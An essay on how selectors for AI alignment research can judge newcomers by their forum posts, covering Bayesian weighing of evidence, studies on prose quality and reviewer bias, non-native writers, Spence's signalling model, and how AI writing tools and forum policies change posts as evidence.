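P(strong, given a good post) = P(good post, given strong) × P(strong) ÷ P(good post)

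The following numbers are invented. Suppose one candidate in ten is strong, and that 40% of strong candidates and 10% of weak ones have a good post. Among 1,000 candidates, the numbers come out like this:

| | Strong | Weak | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good post | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Has no good post | 60 | 810 | 870 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 130 candidates with a good post, 40 are strong, or about 31%. A good post therefore triples the chance that a candidate is strong, but more than two-thirds of the people with good posts are still weak, because weak candidates outnumber strong ones nine to one. Of the 870 without a good post, 60 are strong, or about 7%, which is a small drop from 10% overall. If the selector considered only people with good posts, she would miss 60 of the 100 strong candidates.

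The most important number is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the evidence is among strong candidates than among weak ones. Here it is 40% divided by 10%, or 4. If 20% of weak candidates could produce a good post, the ratio would fall to 2, and a good post would raise the chance that a candidate is strong to only about 18%.

Rarer features can be stronger evidence. Suppose, again inventing the numbers, that 8% of strong candidates and 1% of weak ones have answered a critic by running a new experiment. A candidate who has done this has about a 47% chance of being strong. For a candidate who hasn't, the chance only falls from 10% to about 9.4%, because even strong candidates rarely do it. A selector should therefore give such a reply a lot of weight but not count its absence much against a candidate.

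The selector can multiply the ratio again for every further post only if the posts are independent, meaning that once she knows whether someone is strong, one good post doesn't help her predict whether the next will be good. If they were independent, five good posts with a ratio of 4 each would raise the chance to about 99%. But posts on one theme rarely are. Karvonen's second chess post used the same model as his first, so a hidden fault in the model's training data could have affected both. A writer's mentor may also have suggested the questions for all five posts, and the same friend may have caught the mistakes in all five drafts.

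Suppose instead that after one good post on a theme, a weak candidate has a 70% chance of writing the next one well and a strong candidate has a 90% chance. Each post after the first then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3, and after five posts the chance that the candidate is strong is about 55%, not 99%. One good post on a different problem, written without the same help, would give the selector more evidence than the fifth post on chess.

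### Asking the author

A single post gives little idea of how its author works over a year. Karvonen wrote that his model "basically worked on the first try", so a reader doesn't learn how he behaves when something fails for six weeks. The post suggests he works fast, but a reader has only his word for how long the work took. Since he worked alone, the post also doesn't show whether he can take over a colleague's half-finished code or give up an idea when the rest of the team prefers another.

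Most abandoned ideas never appear in posts. Karvonen's remark about giving up on larger models is a small exception. Kokotajlo's story stops in 2026, and his readers didn't know that he had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which AI systems take over. He had stopped because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write about. He mentioned the draft more than a year later, in a comment, because he thought people who expected AI to develop slowly had agreed with the story without seeing where it was heading.

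An interviewer can learn about an author's research judgment directly by asking why they chose the question and what would change their mind. She could ask Karvonen why he moved to chess instead of collecting more human Othello games, or what probe score would have convinced him that the model wasn't tracking the board. She could also ask why the rating cut-offs are 1516 and 2029 on his blog but 1550 and 2050 on LessWrong.

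People who took their research question from someone else can usually repeat the reason they were given for it, but they tend to have more trouble saying what they would have done if the result had gone the other way, because they never had to make that decision.

Collier's interview shows what such questions can bring out. Kokotajlo told her that he had made his forecasts by asking what the obvious next step was from the technology of 2021, and that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. He had also predicted, wrongly, that AI assistants would play video games with their users. He explained that processing video takes a lot of computing and brings in little extra revenue, and that he "should have done more napkin math" about the business. A selector can learn more about his judgment from that explanation than from whether the prediction was right. His answer about propaganda was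 less satisfying. He thought that he had probably been wrong, but also that the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing, and it is hard to see how such a claim could be proved wrong.

Interviews have their own weaknesses. Some people explain themselves badly under pressure, and an author who is asked about a two-year-old post may remember a neater path to the question than the one they took. Interviewers, like other selectors, also disagree about which projects are worth doing, so it helps to ask for details that don't depend on that judgment, such as which ideas the author dropped and why.

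### Do good posts predict good research?

Karvonen went on to join Nanda's group in the summer of 2024, according to MATS's *Adam Karvonen* page, and worked there on ways to test sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking down what goes on inside a model. His CV now lists first-author papers at three major machine learning conferences and blog posts that reached the front page of the technology site Hacker News three times. This is encouraging, but like Wentworth's grant, it is a single success story.

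It isn't clear that anyone has compared the posts of a whole group of newcomers, good and bad, with the quality of their later research. Until someone does, the 40% and 10% in the example above are guesses, and so is the idea that running a control or answering a critic is a better sign of research ability than, say, having written a lot.

A fair study would need one group of people to score the posts for these features without knowing what became of the authors, and another to judge the later research without having seen the posts. Getting a job wouldn't work as the measure of success, because selectors read posts when hiring, so good posts would appear to predict success even if they had nothing to do with ability.

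A training programme could try it with its own applicants. MATS had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors in the summer of 2024, which is enough for a rough first look but too few to compare half a dozen features reliably. The programme would also have to follow the applicants it turned down. Applicants admitted despite a poor post probably had another strength, such as good code or an excellent reference, so scholars with poor posts might do as well as those with good ones even if posts were a useful guide across all applicants.

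## Whether clear writing means clear thinking

A selector who can't rerun a candidate's experiments can still tell within a paragraph whether the post is pleasant to read, and may be tempted to judge the candidate's thinking by the prose. Some professional writers believe good prose is a sign of good thinking.

### Why revising might improve an idea

The essayist and start-up investor Paul Graham (2025) argued in *Good Writing* that writing that sounds good is more likely to be right. He used "right" to mean that the author reaches true conclusions, picks the ones that matter most and develops each in appropriate detail.

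His argument began with the layout of his first book, when he sometimes had to rewrite a section because it ran one line over the page. To his surprise, he always liked the new version better. He compared this to shaking a bin of objects. The shakes are arbitrary, but the objects pack more tightly because gravity won't let them pack more loosely. In the same way, he thought, a writer who has to redo an awkward passage will never accept a less true version, so any change in the ideas has to be an improvement.

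Graham also pointed out that writers are their own first readers. He rereads some parts of an essay 50 or 100 times, checking whether anything feels wrong, and he notices problems more easily when the sentences flow. While drafting *Good Writing*, he was annoyed that two neighbouring paragraphs shared several phrases. When he fixed the repetition, he found that a problem in the ideas had caused it.

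Neel Nanda similarly says he has often properly understood a research idea only after writing it up, because writing exposes gaps. For example, a student who writes "my program detects lies" has to decide whether she means all lies or only the ones she tested.

This is good advice for writers but less useful to selectors. Graham's evidence is his own experience, and he has had decades of practice. His comparison with gravity works only if the writer can tell which version is truer. A beginner may cut an important qualification because the paragraph reads better without it. Even if revision improves everyone's ideas, it only makes an author's tenth draft better than her first. A selector has to compare different people's final drafts, and a strong candidate's second draft may contain better ideas than a weak candidate's tenth.

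Graham concluded that better-sounding writing is more likely to be internally consistent, but not necessarily true, because a liar can write something beautiful and false by reasoning well from a false premise. If the number of jobs in a country really were fixed, he wrote, immigrants really would be taking other people's jobs. He thought consistency and truth converge if the writer is honest, but an honest writer can also believe a false premise. Someone who sincerely assumes that every advanced AI system will pursue one fixed goal can write an elegant, consistent essay about what follows, and its elegance does not help a reader decide whether the assumption is true.

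Graham also limited his claim to writing that people use to develop ideas. He thought that when somebody builds something or runs an experiment and writes about it afterwards, the ideas are often more in the work than in the writing, so the writing can be bad even though the ideas are good. Much of the thinking in Karvonen's chess project went into choosing the data and comparing his probe with one on an untrained model, so it would have been good work even if he had described it clumsily.

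Some evidence links wording to correctness in published research. Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, in *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science*, used data from 299 attempts to repeat social science studies. The language describing a study helped predict whether its result would hold up, even after they allowed for many other factors, such as the study's design and its authors. But the studies that held up were described in detailed, complex, transparent and confident language, so the finding doesn't support favouring the writing that is easiest to read. The confidence may also have come from having a solid result, in which case a newcomer who copies the tone won't produce more reliable work.

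### The same papers with and without an editor

A selector who likes a well-written post may be responding to better ideas, which the author reached by revising. She may also be rating the ideas higher because the post is easy to read. To measure how much ease of reading raises ratings, researchers have to keep the content fixed and change only the prose.

Feld, Lines and Ross (2024), in *Writing matters*, had professional editors revise 30 papers by 22 economics PhD students at New Zealand universities. Two editors worked on each paper, one mainly on its structure and the other on its words and sentences. They concentrated on the title, abstract and introduction, and together spent about six hours on each paper. They had no training in economics, and the students checked that the edited versions kept the original meaning.

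Thirty economists then rated ten papers each, five in the original version and five in the edited one. None of them saw both versions of the same paper or knew that some papers had been edited. Eighteen writing experts rated the papers' writing in the same way.

The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.60 standard deviations better written than the originals, or 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The economists rated the edited papers 0.20 standard deviations better overall, or 0.4 points. On average, the economists gave a 59% chance that they would accept an original paper for a conference, and a chance 8.4 percentage points higher for an edited one. They also thought the edited papers were 4.1 percentage points more likely to get into a good journal.

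The economists rated the writing in the edited papers only 0.20 standard deviations higher, about the same as the gain in overall quality, and the difference in writing ratings was not statistically significant. They credited the papers with better research at least as much as with better prose, although the research was the same. Only six of the 30 economists guessed that the study was about writing.

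Even an effect of 0.2 standard deviations can matter when a selector interviews few applicants. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and the selector interviews only applicants who score above a bar that one in ten would clear. If editing raised a randomly chosen applicant's score by 0.2 standard deviations, her chance of an interview would rise from 10% to about 14%. This assumes that editing helps forum posts as much as economics papers, and that it helps strong and weak posts equally.

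The second assumption is doubtful. Editing raised the economists' overall ratings by 0.29 standard deviations for the 15 worst-written papers and by 0.12 for the other 15. Feld and colleagues took this as a sign that editing mainly helps poor writers, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

The study has other limits. The economists spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, although the instructions suggested eight, so the study shows how people judge papers when they read quickly. This is probably close to how a recruiter reads a link in an application, but not to how a mentor reads the work of someone she may supervise for a year. Only 18% of the invited economists took part, and their answers did not affect any real conference places. Corinna Lines and Libby Ross work for the firm that edited the papers for NZ$250 each. However, the team registered its plan in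 advance and published its data.

Some of the gain may also have come from making the papers sound more certain. *Writing Matters* (Feld, Lines and Ross, 2023), the discussion-paper version of the study, includes extracts from the editors' guideline, which told them to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue" unless doing so would mislead the reader. Forum authors may need hedges to be honest about their uncertainty, so one who cut too many would mislead careful readers, though the post would impress people reading in a hurry.

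The experiment doesn't refute Graham's claim that the quality of prose and the quality of ideas are hard to change separately. The editors changed the prose alone in six hours, but 28 of the 30 papers were empirical, a kind of writing Graham had exempted. A test of his claim would need essays in which the author develops an idea by writing.

### Long words, bad fonts and faint print

In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) describes five experiments on Stanford undergraduates that tested whether this works.

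In the first, he took extracts from personal statements by applicants for graduate study in English. He replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, or left the text unchanged. Each student read one extract and decided whether to admit its author. The table compares the easiest and hardest versions in each experiment. The first row combines the decision to admit with the student's confidence, on a scale from −7 to 7. The other rows show how intelligent the students thought the author was, from 1 to 7.

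| Students | Text | What made one version harder | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Personal statements | Longest synonyms | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| 39 | A paragraph of Descartes, with his name | A more complex translation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| | The same paragraph, anonymous | A more complex translation | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| 85 | A sociology dissertation abstract | The original long words, which the easier version replaced | 4.80 | 4.26 |
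| 51 | A personal statement | An awkward italic font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| 27 | A personal statement | A printer low on toner | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the first four experiments, readers thought less of the author when the text was harder to read. Oppenheimer suggested that it is difficult to judge intelligence from one page, so people judge by how easy the text is to read instead. The font experiment is the clearest test of this because the words were identical. He printed the instructions in the same awkward font so that the students wouldn't blame the author for choosing it.

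Faint print had the opposite effect. The printer was obviously at fault, and the students seem to have overcorrected for it, rating the author higher than students with a clean copy did. With only 27 students, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the result suggests that telling selectors to make allowances for bad prose could bias them in favor of people who write badly.

The evidence is weaker than Oppenheimer claimed. He described the main results of the first two experiments as reliable, but his reported test statistics give p-values of about 0.09 and 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The font result is significant only on a one-sided test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. In the first three experiments, he also tested whether difficulty in reading explained the lower ratings, and found clear support only in the first. All the readers were students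 at one university, and none was an expert judging work in their own field.

He also cited research in which students who used more long words in class assignments tended to get higher exam grades. Long words may therefore be a mild sign of ability that readers hold against the author. A selector who prefers plain prose could reject some good candidates who write in an academic style.

### When plain writing counts against the author

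An older experiment found that simpler prose could lower academics' ratings of research. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, simplified the concluding sections of four management papers by cutting unnecessary words, replacing difficult ones and splitting long sentences. He also wrote harder versions of two of them. He asked 32 management professors and lecturers at Wharton, New York University and Columbia to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7. The easy version got the lowest average rating for all four papers. For one paper, it scored 3.2, compared with 3.9 for the original and 3.6 for the harder version.

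Armstrong thought this gave only modest support to the idea that obscurity impresses people, because he had used just four passages. He was also not a professional editor, and one of the four papers was his own.

His changes were much more drastic than those in the economics study. A formula that estimates the years of schooling a reader needs put his easy passages at about 8 to 10 and the originals at 14 to 17. Feld's editors lowered the introductions only from 15.3 to 14.7 on a similar formula. Academics may well like smoother prose but distrust it when it no longer sounds like their field. If so, a newcomer who explains an alignment result in everyday words could impress a grant-maker who isn't a specialist but lose credibility with a researcher who is.

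### Writers working in a second language

Graham thought clumsy writing was an even better guide than beautiful writing to whether ideas are right, because something that seems clumsily written will usually have got the ideas wrong too. That rule is risky for judging people who learned English as adults, because their writing can be clumsy for reasons unrelated to their ideas.

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, tested whether scholars rate research lower when it is written with unusual grammar. They had native Chinese speakers translate four research abstracts about language and communication into Chinese and back into English. Then they corrected any changes in the science but kept the unusual grammar, such as "development of the tone in bilingual child". Scholars rated the scientific quality of the abstracts without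 knowing anything about the authors.

The abstracts in non-standard English got lower ratings (p = 0.048), but only 37 people finished the survey, and because of a setup mistake, half of the participants saw all four abstracts in standard English. When Politzer-Ahles and colleagues dropped the people who hadn't finished, the difference was in the same direction but no longer significant (p = 0.18). They called the results inconclusive. They also hadn't checked whether readers understood both versions equally well.

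The economics study is indirectly better evidence on this point. Only four of the 22 writers in it were native English speakers, so it largely measured what six hours of editing does for people writing in a second language. More than half of the economists who judged the papers were not native speakers either, so it would be wrong to attribute the effect to native speakers' fussiness about grammar.

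Writing in a second language also takes longer. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. Among researchers with a single English-language paper, those from countries with moderate English proficiency took about 51% longer than native speakers to write a first draft in English, and those from countries with low proficiency took about 30% longer. Non-native speakers estimated that they would need less time to write the same paper in their first language than native speakers needed in theirs, so they don't seem to be slow writers in general.

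In the same group, 38% of the researchers from countries with moderate English proficiency, 36% of those from countries with low proficiency and 14% of native speakers said that a journal had rejected a paper of theirs because of the writing. These are self-reports, and authors don't always know why a journal rejected their paper. The survey also covered only people who had published at least one paper in English, so it missed anyone who gave up before publishing one.

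The extra drafting time had disappeared among researchers who had published more papers. A selector who judges newcomers by their prose is therefore judging them when language holds them back most and they have the least other work to show. In the survey by Amano and colleagues, Japanese researchers tended to pay for professional editing, while those from poorer countries with low English proficiency mostly had neither a paid editor nor a friend to check their papers. Free language models have presumably narrowed that gap since.

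Selectors who read only English will also miss some work. According to *Language, economic and gender disparities widen the scientific productivity gap*, non-native English speakers in the early and middle stages of their careers had published more peer-reviewed papers across all languages than native speakers. A candidate with one awkward English post may have several good ones in Portuguese, which a selector would have to ask about.

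Only some kinds of clumsy writing weaken an argument. A missing "the" doesn't, but changing the meaning of a key term partway through or drawing a conclusion stronger than the result supports does. Authors make the last two mistakes in their first language too.

### How much the prose should count

If the job is running experiments, rating the same work higher because it is better written is a bias. The economics papers scored higher on average after about six hours' work by editors who knew no economics, and an employer can buy that kind of editing for a new colleague far more easily than judgment about which experiment to run. A team of several people also needs only one or two good writers.

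But most researchers have to explain their results to somebody. Feld and colleagues call writing an important aspect of a paper's quality, because other scientists, policy makers and the public need to understand it. Nanda says he generally ignores papers he doesn't understand, or assumes they are nonsense unless he has strong evidence otherwise. An independent researcher on a grant, with no co-author to rewrite her introduction, could do excellent work that readers like Nanda never understand. Clear explanation is part of her job, and a post shows how well she does it.

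A selector should look at whether readers can follow the explanation, which most measures of polish don't capture. A post with short, stiff sentences and a labelled chart may explain an experiment better than a witty one. The simplest check is to have a colleague read the post once and say what the author found.

### Judging notes instead of prose

Feld and colleagues thought gatekeepers would find it difficult to ignore the quality of writing, and the students who read faint printouts seem to have overcorrected. It may be easier to remove the prose before anyone judges the work.

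One person summarises the post in plain notes that cover the question, each main claim, the evidence for it (including the numbers), the other explanations the author tested, and anything important that is missing. A second person, who has not seen the post, scores the notes. Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers, finds it much faster and easier to comment on a bullet-point outline than on eight pages of dense prose. He thinks a paper should make one to three specific claims, and for most posts one is probably enough.

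The notes on Karvonen's first chess post might read:

- Question: does a language model trained on human chess games keep track of the board?
- Claim: yes. A simple probe gets 98.6% of squares right.
- Comparison: about 71% on an untrained model.
- Missing: no test of whether the model uses this information to choose its moves.

The notes keep nearly everything that makes the post impressive. Suppose instead that someone has written 2,000 graceful words on the danger that AI systems will deceive their developers. The notes might read, "AI systems could learn to deceive people, this would be hard to detect, and more researchers should study it." The scorer would see at once that the author had added nothing to what the field already believed.

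Selectors can also ask candidates for the notes. For someone writing in a second language, five plain lines are much less work than an essay, and the candidate could write them in their first language if a colleague reads it. An author who can't state the main claim in one sentence may not have a main claim. But candidates can get help with notes as easily as with prose, so when the decision is important, it is safer for the selector or a colleague to write them.

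Notes don't remove the problem completely. The note-taker will understand a clear post better than a muddled one, and may supply a missing step without noticing. Researchers could measure how much this matters by adapting the design of the economics study. People would write notes on the original and edited versions of the same papers, and economists would score only the notes. If the notes on the edited papers still scored higher, the editors had probably made the content easier to find. If the gap disappeared, the economists in the first study had been rewarding the prose.

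Notes also work better for some posts than others. A conceptual post's whole contribution may be a definition, and a paraphrase can lose a word the definition depends on. The note-taker should copy such a definition exactly, even if it is badly written.

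## What language models have done to writing as evidence

The editors in the economics experiment spent about six hours on each paper. A language model such as ChatGPT or Claude can polish a draft in seconds and can also write one. Good prose was already an unreliable guide to good thinking, and economists have a simple model for working out how much less reliable easy access to AI help makes it.

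### Why a signal has to cost weak candidates more

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, compared hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because employers can't know in advance how productive an applicant will be and have to go by what they can see. He called the visible things that applicants can change "signals", and his main example was education.

Michael Spence argued that a signal can separate able applicants from others only if it costs the able ones less. Otherwise everyone makes the same choice, and the employer learns nothing. Costs include time and unpleasantness as well as money.

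In his example, weak workers are worth 1 to the employer and strong workers are worth 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive, and each unit costs a weak worker 1 and a strong worker ½. If the employer believes that anyone with at least y* units is strong, he pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Pay rises only at y*, so each worker chooses either no education or exactly y* units.

- A weak worker ends up with 1 if she gets no education and 2 − y* if she does. She goes without if 1 > 2 − y*, which means y* is more than 1.
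- A strong worker ends up with 1 if he gets no education and 2 − y*/2 if he does. He gets it if 2 − y*/2 > 1, which means y* is less than 2.

If the employer sets the bar between 1 and 2, only strong workers get the education. He then finds that educated workers are better, and keeps believing it. With a bar of 0.5, both groups would get the education, and he would overpay the weak workers.

Posts can work in the same way if selectors favour people who write good ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clear, well-informed post takes a strong newcomer 15 hours and a weak one 60, because the weak one keeps getting stuck. If both would spend up to 40 hours for a better chance of a grant, only the strong newcomer writes the post. With a model to explain the literature and draft the text, the post might take the strong newcomer 2 hours and the weak one 4. The weak newcomer still needs twice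 as long, but 4 hours is well under 40, so both publish.

Spence noted that a signal can separate people by one ability and not by another. The time it took to write a post used to depend partly on how well the author understood the subject and partly on her English. By making drafting faster, language models have reduced the unfair extra time that people writing in a second language had to spend. They have also reduced the extra time needed by people who understood the subject less well, which had made posts useful evidence for selectors.

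If AI cut everyone's costs in Spence's example to a tenth, the employer could still separate the groups by setting the bar between 10 and 20. A selector can try something similar by expecting more of a post, such as a new experiment where a good summary used to be enough. This works only while strong people find the new task easier than others do. If a model makes the task equally easy for everybody, no bar will separate the groups. A higher bar also shuts out people who write without AI or can't pay for the best models.

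In the earlier example with invented numbers, 40% of strong candidates and 10% of weak ones had a good post. Suppose that, because of AI drafting, 50% of strong candidates and 30% of weak ones now have a fluent post. Among 1,000 candidates, 100 of whom are strong, 50 strong and 270 weak candidates would have posts. A fluent post would then raise the chance that a candidate is strong from 10% to only about 16%, whereas a good post used to raise it to 31%. The selector would also have 320 posts to read instead of 130, though these would include ten more by strong candidates, who may have had good ideas before but no time to write them up.

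### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) looks for this kind of change on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The study covers about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and their 2.7 million applications. It compares jobs posted before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with later ones.

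They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each one addressed the particular job, including whether the writer had read the details and understood the goal. Proposals nearly identical to another by the same person got no marks for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other. For most applicants, the website's click records also showed the time between opening the job page and applying.

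| | Before ChatGPT | Late March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that helped an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing the job with five stars, per extra point of score | +1.7 percentage points | About zero |

Before ChatGPT, a tailored proposal took effort to write, and freelancers who made the effort tended to do the job well. Employers cared more about tailoring than polish, and they weren't clearly willing to pay more for a freelancer whose proposal only listed relevant skills and experience in correct, professional English.

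In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal in one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.88 on average, and they scored lower the longer applicants spent on them. The time a freelancer spent on an application still predicted good work almost as well as before, but employers could no longer infer that time from the text.

Galdin and Silbert also used data from before ChatGPT to model the market and simulate hiring if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Nobody has observed changes of that size in real hiring, and real employers in 2024 still paid something for a tailored proposal.

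The website's applicant pool also changed after ChatGPT's release. The average job attracted 63 applications, up from 29, and more of them came from people who had never won a job there. Before the release, applicants spent an average of about a minute and a half reading the job description and writing a short proposal. A post about an experiment takes far longer and can contain a result that others can check, so it has probably lost less of its value.

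In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) modelled how evaluators judge job applications and business pitches, and showed that applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce evaluators' mistakes. In Spence's terms, AI could help if it saved strong applicants more effort than weak ones.

*Labor market signals* reports two field experiments on cover letters with less encouraging results, because language models improved weaker applicants' letters most. The better letters did not lead to more interviews, since most of the improvements were in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

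### Research papers that sound impressive

Researchers also use language models to write. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024, AI had modified up to 22% of the text they examined in computer science papers.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested whether complex writing still goes with good research. Their data included 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. They measured complexity by sentence and word length. They counted a preprint posted from 2023 on as successful if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. To guess which authors had used AI, they compared the wording of each abstract with older abstracts and with GPT-3.5 rewrites of those older abstracts.

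More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers that seemed to have had AI help. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in the reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. They found it again when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

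The study is about the impression that an author sounds like an expert, which can influence a selector, as fluency can. It isn't about fluency itself, because complexity on this measure is nearly the opposite of ease of reading.

Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the reversal. Their method uses only abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit AI-generated text. The AI-assisted papers it finds may therefore come mainly from careless authors, who would probably do weaker research with or without AI. So the study doesn't show that AI help makes research worse, but it gives a selector a reason to distrust an impressive tone in a post with obvious traces of AI.

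### A reviewer with 100 applications

Niels Warncke, an alignment researcher, reviewed more than 100 applications in one week. Almost all the applicants had used Claude to polish their writing, which the rules allowed if they disclosed it. He had not disliked Claude's style before, although he had noticed that it described many things as interesting or important. That had seemed reasonable in his own conversations with Claude, which were mostly about things that interested him. But the applications used the same enthusiastic phrases about everything, and he began to read them as noise.

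He concluded that style had very little connection to content, and that allowing applicants to write with AI had been a mistake. He had allowed it because he thought a ban would be hard to enforce and that it was better to ask for disclosure. If he wrote the instructions again, he would tell applicants not to use AI, because it diluted their thoughts and made their answers look like those of 50 other people. Spence's model would predict this when almost everybody can produce the signal.

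One reader suggested having a model rewrite every application in the reviewer's preferred style, which resembles scoring plain notes instead of prose. Warncke thought the rewriting might save time without changing the scores much, but he was uneasy about reading each candidate's writing through two language models instead of one.

This is one person's impression of one batch, and he didn't report how the applicants he favoured turned out. He also couldn't have been sure which applicants had obeyed a ban.

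### What the forums require

LessWrong's 2025 policy allowed established users to write with AI if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result, spent at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoided the typical style of a chatbot. The moderators later admitted that the style rule had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced mostly consistently on new users and very inconsistently on everyone else.

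In March 2026 LessWrong began requiring authors to put AI text in a labelled block that shows which model produced it. The rule covers text that a model wrote and a person edited, as well as text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. Light editing and code are exempt. Authors may use facts and arguments found with a model's help if they put them in their own words. The site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on an AI detector, not counting text in labelled blocks. This now applies to established users too. A newcomer's first post is unlikely to be approved if it consists largely of labelled blocks.

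The moderators' reason for this also matters to selectors. They regard a post as testimony about what its author thinks. If a post says a result surprised the author, readers assume it did. If they ask why the author is so confident about a claim, they don't want to hear that a model wrote the sentence and the author isn't that confident. A selector who admires a candidate's careful "about 10% likely" needs to know that the candidate made the estimate.

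Neel Nanda objected that the rule treated very different kinds of AI help alike. He often dictates a rough draft, gives the recording to Google's Gemini with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He listed four of his posts that had substantial AI help, including his advice on getting into his field, and feared that the label would lead readers to ignore them. A moderator replied that transcription with light editing was fine, and someone with access to the site's detector reported that all four posts scored 0.0.

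Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a post as much as if they had written it themselves. The moderator did not trust people to judge this correctly. He had been surprised by how often users, including some with high karma, got it wrong.

The first version of the Effective Altruism Forum's AI policy, in May 2026, required authors to disclose AI use at the top of their posts. Tremlett and Francis (2026) reported in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that some people disclosed AI use when they didn't need to, while others posted low-effort AI text with a note claiming they had edited it substantially.

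In July the forum dropped the requirement and started running posts through Pangram, an AI detector. A post gets either no label or one of three labels, from "Partly AI-written" to "~Entirely AI Written", depending on its score. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a small amount of AI text go unlabelled, and authors can dispute a label.

These labels are about who wrote the sentences, and a different person or model may have had the ideas. Brad West, a forum user, pointed out that one person could accept a chatbot's faulty research and write it up in their own words, while another could check every step of the reasoning and work through several drafts with a model. Only the second post would be likely to get a label, though its author had done more of the thinking. Authors can also see their label while drafting, so anyone who wants to avoid one can keep rewording the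 post until it disappears.

### What Anthropic asks of applicants

Anthropic relaxed its rules while LessWrong tightened its enforcement. *Anthropic issues ironic warning to job applicants* (Burleigh, 2025) reported in May that the company's job adverts asked applicants not to use AI assistants. Anthropic wanted to see their personal interest in the company and judge how well they communicated without AI.

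By 10 July the advice had changed. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) advises applicants to write the first draft of their answers themselves and then refine it with Claude. They can also use Claude to practise for interviews, but not in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company says so.

Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial reason to welcome its use. Still, the division is sensible because it allows help with polishing but not where the company is trying to observe ability. It is hard to check that an applicant wrote the first draft, though, so Warncke's problem could arise at Anthropic too.

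### Why not judge the result alone?

Several people on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that readers should care whether a post is good, not who typed it. Dawn Drescher compared AI drafting to busy senior researchers talking through their ideas and leaving junior colleagues to write them up. Employers also want people who work well with AI. Anthropic says it is looking for people who "excel at collaborating with AI", and a researcher who refuses to use it may get less done.

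Fairness is another argument for allowing the use of language models. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more preprints after they apparently started using them. Depending on the preprint server, the increase was 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. Some of the people who gained most had probably been losing time to writing in English.

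It doesn't matter whether the candidate or a language model typed a post, but a selector needs to know what the candidate added, as well as how good the post is. The selector reads the post to predict what the candidate will do next year on a different problem. If a model supplied the idea, an employer can get similar ideas from the model without hiring anybody.

Take the student whose lie detector turned out to measure the length of a statement. If a model only tidied up her account, the post is still good evidence about her. If she asked a model what might be wrong with her result, got a dozen suggestions, and saw that the one about length was worth a day's work, that also shows research judgment. But if the model suggested the check, ran it and wrote the paragraph, and she pasted it in without thinking, the post could look the same and show very little about her.

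Selectors who care about skill with AI can test it directly. They could give every candidate the same AI-written analysis containing a serious mistake, an hour to review it, and permission to use any model. This would be fairer than an unaided test to people who rely heavily on AI and will be able to use it at work. One LessWrong commenter, who used Claude to turn unusual thoughts into normal language, estimated that it accounted for 40–50% of their thinking process. An unaided test would underrate that person for a job where Claude is available, while a polished post would leave the selector unsure how much of the thinking was theirs.

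### How far to trust a detector

Tremlett and Francis say that Pangram has been "remarkably accurate", but this is their impression as moderators, and they give no error rate. Even if the error rate were known, the chance that a flagged post is AI-written would also depend on how common AI writing is among the posts a selector is checking.

Suppose a detector flags 90% of AI-written posts and 2% of human-written ones. If 500 of 1,000 posts are AI-written, it flags 450 AI-written posts and 10 human-written ones, so about 98% of the flags are right. If only 50 of the 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 45 AI-written posts and 19 human-written ones, so only about 70% of the flags are right. A selector should therefore trust a flag more among anonymous first submissions than among candidates recommended by mentors who know their writing, where AI-written posts are probably rarer.

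Detectors also miss a lot of AI-assisted writing. Nanda's four posts got the lowest possible score despite the substantial AI help he described. In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, a commenter who was apparently a moderator wrote that AI submissions had become much harder to recognise within a month or two. People may also overrate their own ability to spot AI writing. Burleigh cites a 2024 CV Genius survey in which about 74% of hiring managers said they could tell when an applicant had used AI, but that figure measures only their confidence.

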